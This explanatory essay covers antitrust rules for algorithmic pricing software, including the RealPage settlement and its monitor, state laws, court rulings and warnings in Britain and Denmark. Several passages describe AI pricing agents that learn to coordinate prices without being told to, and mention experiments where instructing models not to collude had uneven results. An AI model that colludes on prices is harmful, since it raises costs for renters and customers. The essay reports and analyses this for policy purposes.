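The cap on daily changes is a small setting, but it can make rents fall more slowly than they recover. Suppose a program lets a recommended rent of $2,000 rise by 5% a day but fall by only 2%. In a slump, the rent would take six days to fall below $1,800. When demand recovered, it could return to $2,000 in three days. With a cap of 5% in both directions, each change would take three days.

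The rule on lease targets resembles the electricity rules against withholding, because a landlord who plans to fill fewer apartments can charge more for the rest. If the software aimed for fewer leases in many buildings at once, tenants would have fewer other apartments to rent.

None of these limits requires anyone to know the competitive rent. An inspector can check whether a cap is the same in both directions by reading the program or changing the setting. RealPage can also comply regardless of what its customers or competitors do, which was one of the requirements for a workable region.

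### Who checks the software?

The court is to appoint a monitor selected by the Justice Department and paid by RealPage. The monitor can inspect the software's code, documents on how RealPage trains its models, and records of how the software sets prices. The monitor reports to the department every year and serves for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months. The reports are confidential except in some legal proceedings, so renters and researchers are unlikely to learn what the monitor finds.

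The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four. During the first five years, the department can also reopen the case if it decides the terms have not fully addressed the alleged violations. The court would then have to find a reasonable probability that the department was right before ordering further measures. The power to reopen the case is a useful safeguard when nobody knows how firms will adapt, though it gives RealPage less certainty than an ordinary settlement would.

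The monitor's listed tasks include checking whether RealPage follows the rules, but not measuring rents. Landlords in one city can still use the same program, with models trained partly on each other's old records, and can all feed it the same advertised rents. Calder-Wang and Kim could not show which part of the software caused the higher rents they found. The settlement should lower rents if confidential data caused the increase, but it may have little effect if the cause was landlords' shared use of one program.

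Before the judge approved the settlement, the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Files Comments with DOJ on Proposed RealPage Settlement* questioned whether its terms would stop RealPage from serving as an "algorithmic cartel manager". Researchers could test this by comparing rents before and after the terms take effect, both in cities where many landlords use the software and in cities where few do.

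Other cases against RealPage have continued. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's case was still active. *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a federal court has since let a group of states press their claims against RealPage and three landlords. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved a settlement of nearly $360 million in October in a private class action brought by renters.

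### A settlement that works as a design standard

The RealPage judgment also affects other vendors, because the Justice Department refers to it in settlements with landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) with Willow Bridge, a large property manager, generally bars the company from using outside software that uses other owners' confidential data, even for training. But Willow Bridge may use any product that meets the terms of the RealPage judgment. If it buys from a vendor other than RealPage, that vendor must certify that its product meets either Willow Bridge's limits or RealPage's.

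A September settlement gives another property manager, Pinnacle, a strong reason to obtain such a certificate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), if Pinnacle uses another company's product without one, the court will appoint a monitor at Pinnacle's expense. The department may also inspect the code of Pinnacle's own pricing software.

A vendor that wants to sell to these landlords therefore has a written list of acceptable designs. In practice, the list is a permitted region for rental software, although it began as a settlement with one company. But a vendor's own certificate is weaker evidence than an inspection of the code, and a landlord that has not settled can buy any software.

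The judgment is also only a partial safe harbour, because it releases RealPage only from federal civil claims about its conduct before the complaint. States remain free to impose stricter rules, and some have done so. A lawyer for RealPage nonetheless praised the department's "willingness to bless the legality" of the company's product changes.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Connecticut have each passed a law on shared pricing software. The law firm summary Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* sets out the main differences, to which the table adds California's conditions for a violation:

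| | California (AB 325) | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Markets | All industries | Residential rents | Residential rents |
| Does it cover software that uses rivals' public data? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What is illegal | Using or supplying a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to follow its recommendation | Setting rents or lease terms with software that analyses several landlords' data | Using such software to set rents or occupancy |

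California defines a common pricing algorithm broadly, as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term. The statute prohibits using one only when there is also a conspiracy or coercion, so two shops that happen to buy the same repricer do not break this law merely by using it. The law firm Morrison Foerster omits this requirement when it describes the law as banning the use of such algorithms.

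California's change to court procedure may matter more. Plaintiffs there must still allege a plausible conspiracy, but they no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, as *Twombly* requires in federal cases. More of them should therefore reach discovery, where they can demand a firm's code.

Under this definition, the two sellers would not be using a common algorithm if each wrote their own program. But if both used the same language model and gave it each other's public prices, a court might decide that they were using one. They would still be liable only if they had conspired or one had coerced the other, and conspiracy and coercion are both unlikely when two agents have learned to follow each other without being told to.

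New York's law applies even without coercion, and it covers old and public data as well as confidential records. A landlord can look up ten competitors' advertised rents by hand and use them freely, but software that does the same for several landlords may be illegal. RealPage challenged the law in November 2025, arguing that it violates the constitutional rights to free speech and due process. The free-speech argument is harder to dismiss against New York's law than it would be against Connecticut's, because New York restricts vendors' advice based on public information.

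Connecticut's law exempts public data, which brings it closer to the RealPage judgment. But it covers anonymous data from a third party, so a vendor cannot avoid the law by removing landlords' names.

### How much data sharing will a court accept?

Outside housing, American firms have to work out the limits from court decisions, which are inconsistent. In December 2025, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a case against Datacomp, which supplies price information to companies that rent out sites for mobile homes. The plaintiffs alleged that Datacomp distributed detailed current and future prices with the companies' names attached, which is far more than the safety zones ever allowed. But Datacomp did not recommend prices, and the court held that the fact that the companies had given it confidential data was not enough to show an agreement.

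The same court let a case against MultiPlan go ahead. MultiPlan recommends how much health insurers should pay doctors outside their networks. An insurer that pays too little risks losing customers, so the court inferred that insurers would probably not have used the service this way unless their rivals were doing so too. The plaintiffs also alleged that the insurers exchanged sensitive data through MultiPlan.

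The judges made these decisions at an early stage, based only on the plaintiffs' allegations. The decisions suggest that software carries the most legal risk when it combines confidential data with recommendations. The Third Circuit's July 2026 ruling on the Atlantic City hotels fits that pattern. The hotels allegedly gave current confidential data to a common platform, knew that their rivals did too, and followed its advice very often.

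The Justice Department's advice to firms is similarly broad. In a speech that September, Daniel Glad, a department official, told companies to "know what data go in, where the outputs go". A firm can follow this advice and still not know whether a judge would object to data that are three months old or averaged across four competitors.

### Warnings in Britain and Denmark

In its March 2026 statement, the CMA also advised firms not to let a rival's confidential information influence their prices, even if they never see the information themselves. It advised firms that use language models to test how the model responds to different prompts and to consider instructing it not to collude. Such instructions have had uneven results in experiments, so a firm would need to test the agent after adding one.

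The CMA offers leniency to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and up to £250,000 to people who report a cartel. Firms that break the law can be fined up to 10% of their annual turnover. The law firm Bristows notes that the CMA holds a firm responsible for an AI agent's conduct as it would for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. Like Sethi's argument about American law, this establishes who is responsible for the agent but not whether two agents have made an agreement.

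The CMA has also opened an investigation in the hotel industry. But the main British example of illegal use of pricing software is still the 2016 poster case, which involved an agreement between people.

Denmark has gone a little further. In May 2026, according to Bristows, its competition authority formally warned the supplier of an AI accounting assistant that compared each user's fees with those of other users. In the authority's example, the assistant suggests that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they charge less than the local average.

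Advice like this can raise prices even if no carpenter ever sees another's fees. Suppose five carpenters charge 400, 450, 500, 550 and 600 kroner an hour, for an average of 500. If the two cheapest raise their prices to 500, the average becomes 530, and three carpenters are now below it. If the assistant keeps giving the same advice and everyone follows it, all five end up close to 600. A rule that allowed only averages would not prevent this. A rule like RealPage's on daily changes, which requires equal treatment of rises and falls, addresses this more directly, because the assistant would also have to tell expensive carpenters to charge less.

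*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), from France's Autorité de la concurrence, finds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Competing sellers are therefore likely to choose among the same few suppliers. Prices in Lee's experiment depended heavily on the model, so one supplier's choices could affect prices in many markets at once. But having so few suppliers could also let an authority test most of the underlying models without inspecting every seller.

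### Are limits on data the right ones?

Limits on data and features have become popular partly because a regulator doesn't have to estimate costs, demand or a competitive price to set them, and a vendor can build one compliant product and sell it to everyone. Firms can also keep using pricing software and get most of its benefits.

But in work from 2025 and 2026, Harrington has criticised bans on inputs, and the experiments give good reasons to share his doubts. A ban on confidential data would not have affected Calvano's agents, which used only public prices, or Wu and Zeevi's sellers, which ignored their rivals. New York's approach might even encourage pricing like that of Wu and Zeevi's sellers, because landlords who can no longer use software that analyses rivals' rents may switch to software that estimates demand only from their own records.

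A ban can also stop useful sharing, such as the borrowing of records that the RealPage judgment allows for new buildings. Hartline and colleagues showed in 2026 that a ban on every implicit exchange of information would rule out the kind of learning that leads to competitive prices.

These objections apply much more strongly to a ban on public data than to a ban on pooling confidential records. A shop has to know its rival's price to undercut it, but it rarely needs to know the rival's unsold stock, future discounts or software settings, which are more useful for coordinating. Connecticut's law and the RealPage judgment are therefore easier to defend than New York's law. Both address only one way software can raise prices, and a regulator should not expect them to affect the others.

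Some lawyers and officials think no new rules are needed. The Justice Department treats pricing software as a new way to commit an existing offence, and Glad presented the Atlantic City ruling as an application of familiar principles. Supporters can also point to how little field evidence exists on independent agents, and to the cost of rules that cover thousands of small sellers who have harmed nobody. The settlements with RealPage and its landlords suggest that existing law can change how a large vendor designs its products.

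Yet the RealPage, Datacomp, MultiPlan and casino-hotel cases all involved a common supplier that plaintiffs could accuse of organising an agreement. When each seller runs its own agent on public prices, there is no such supplier to accuse, and the new state laws and the RealPage judgment do not apply. The CMA and the Bundeskartellamt could investigate such a market under their existing powers. In the United States, a legislature would probably have to act first, except in industries like electricity that have their own regulator.
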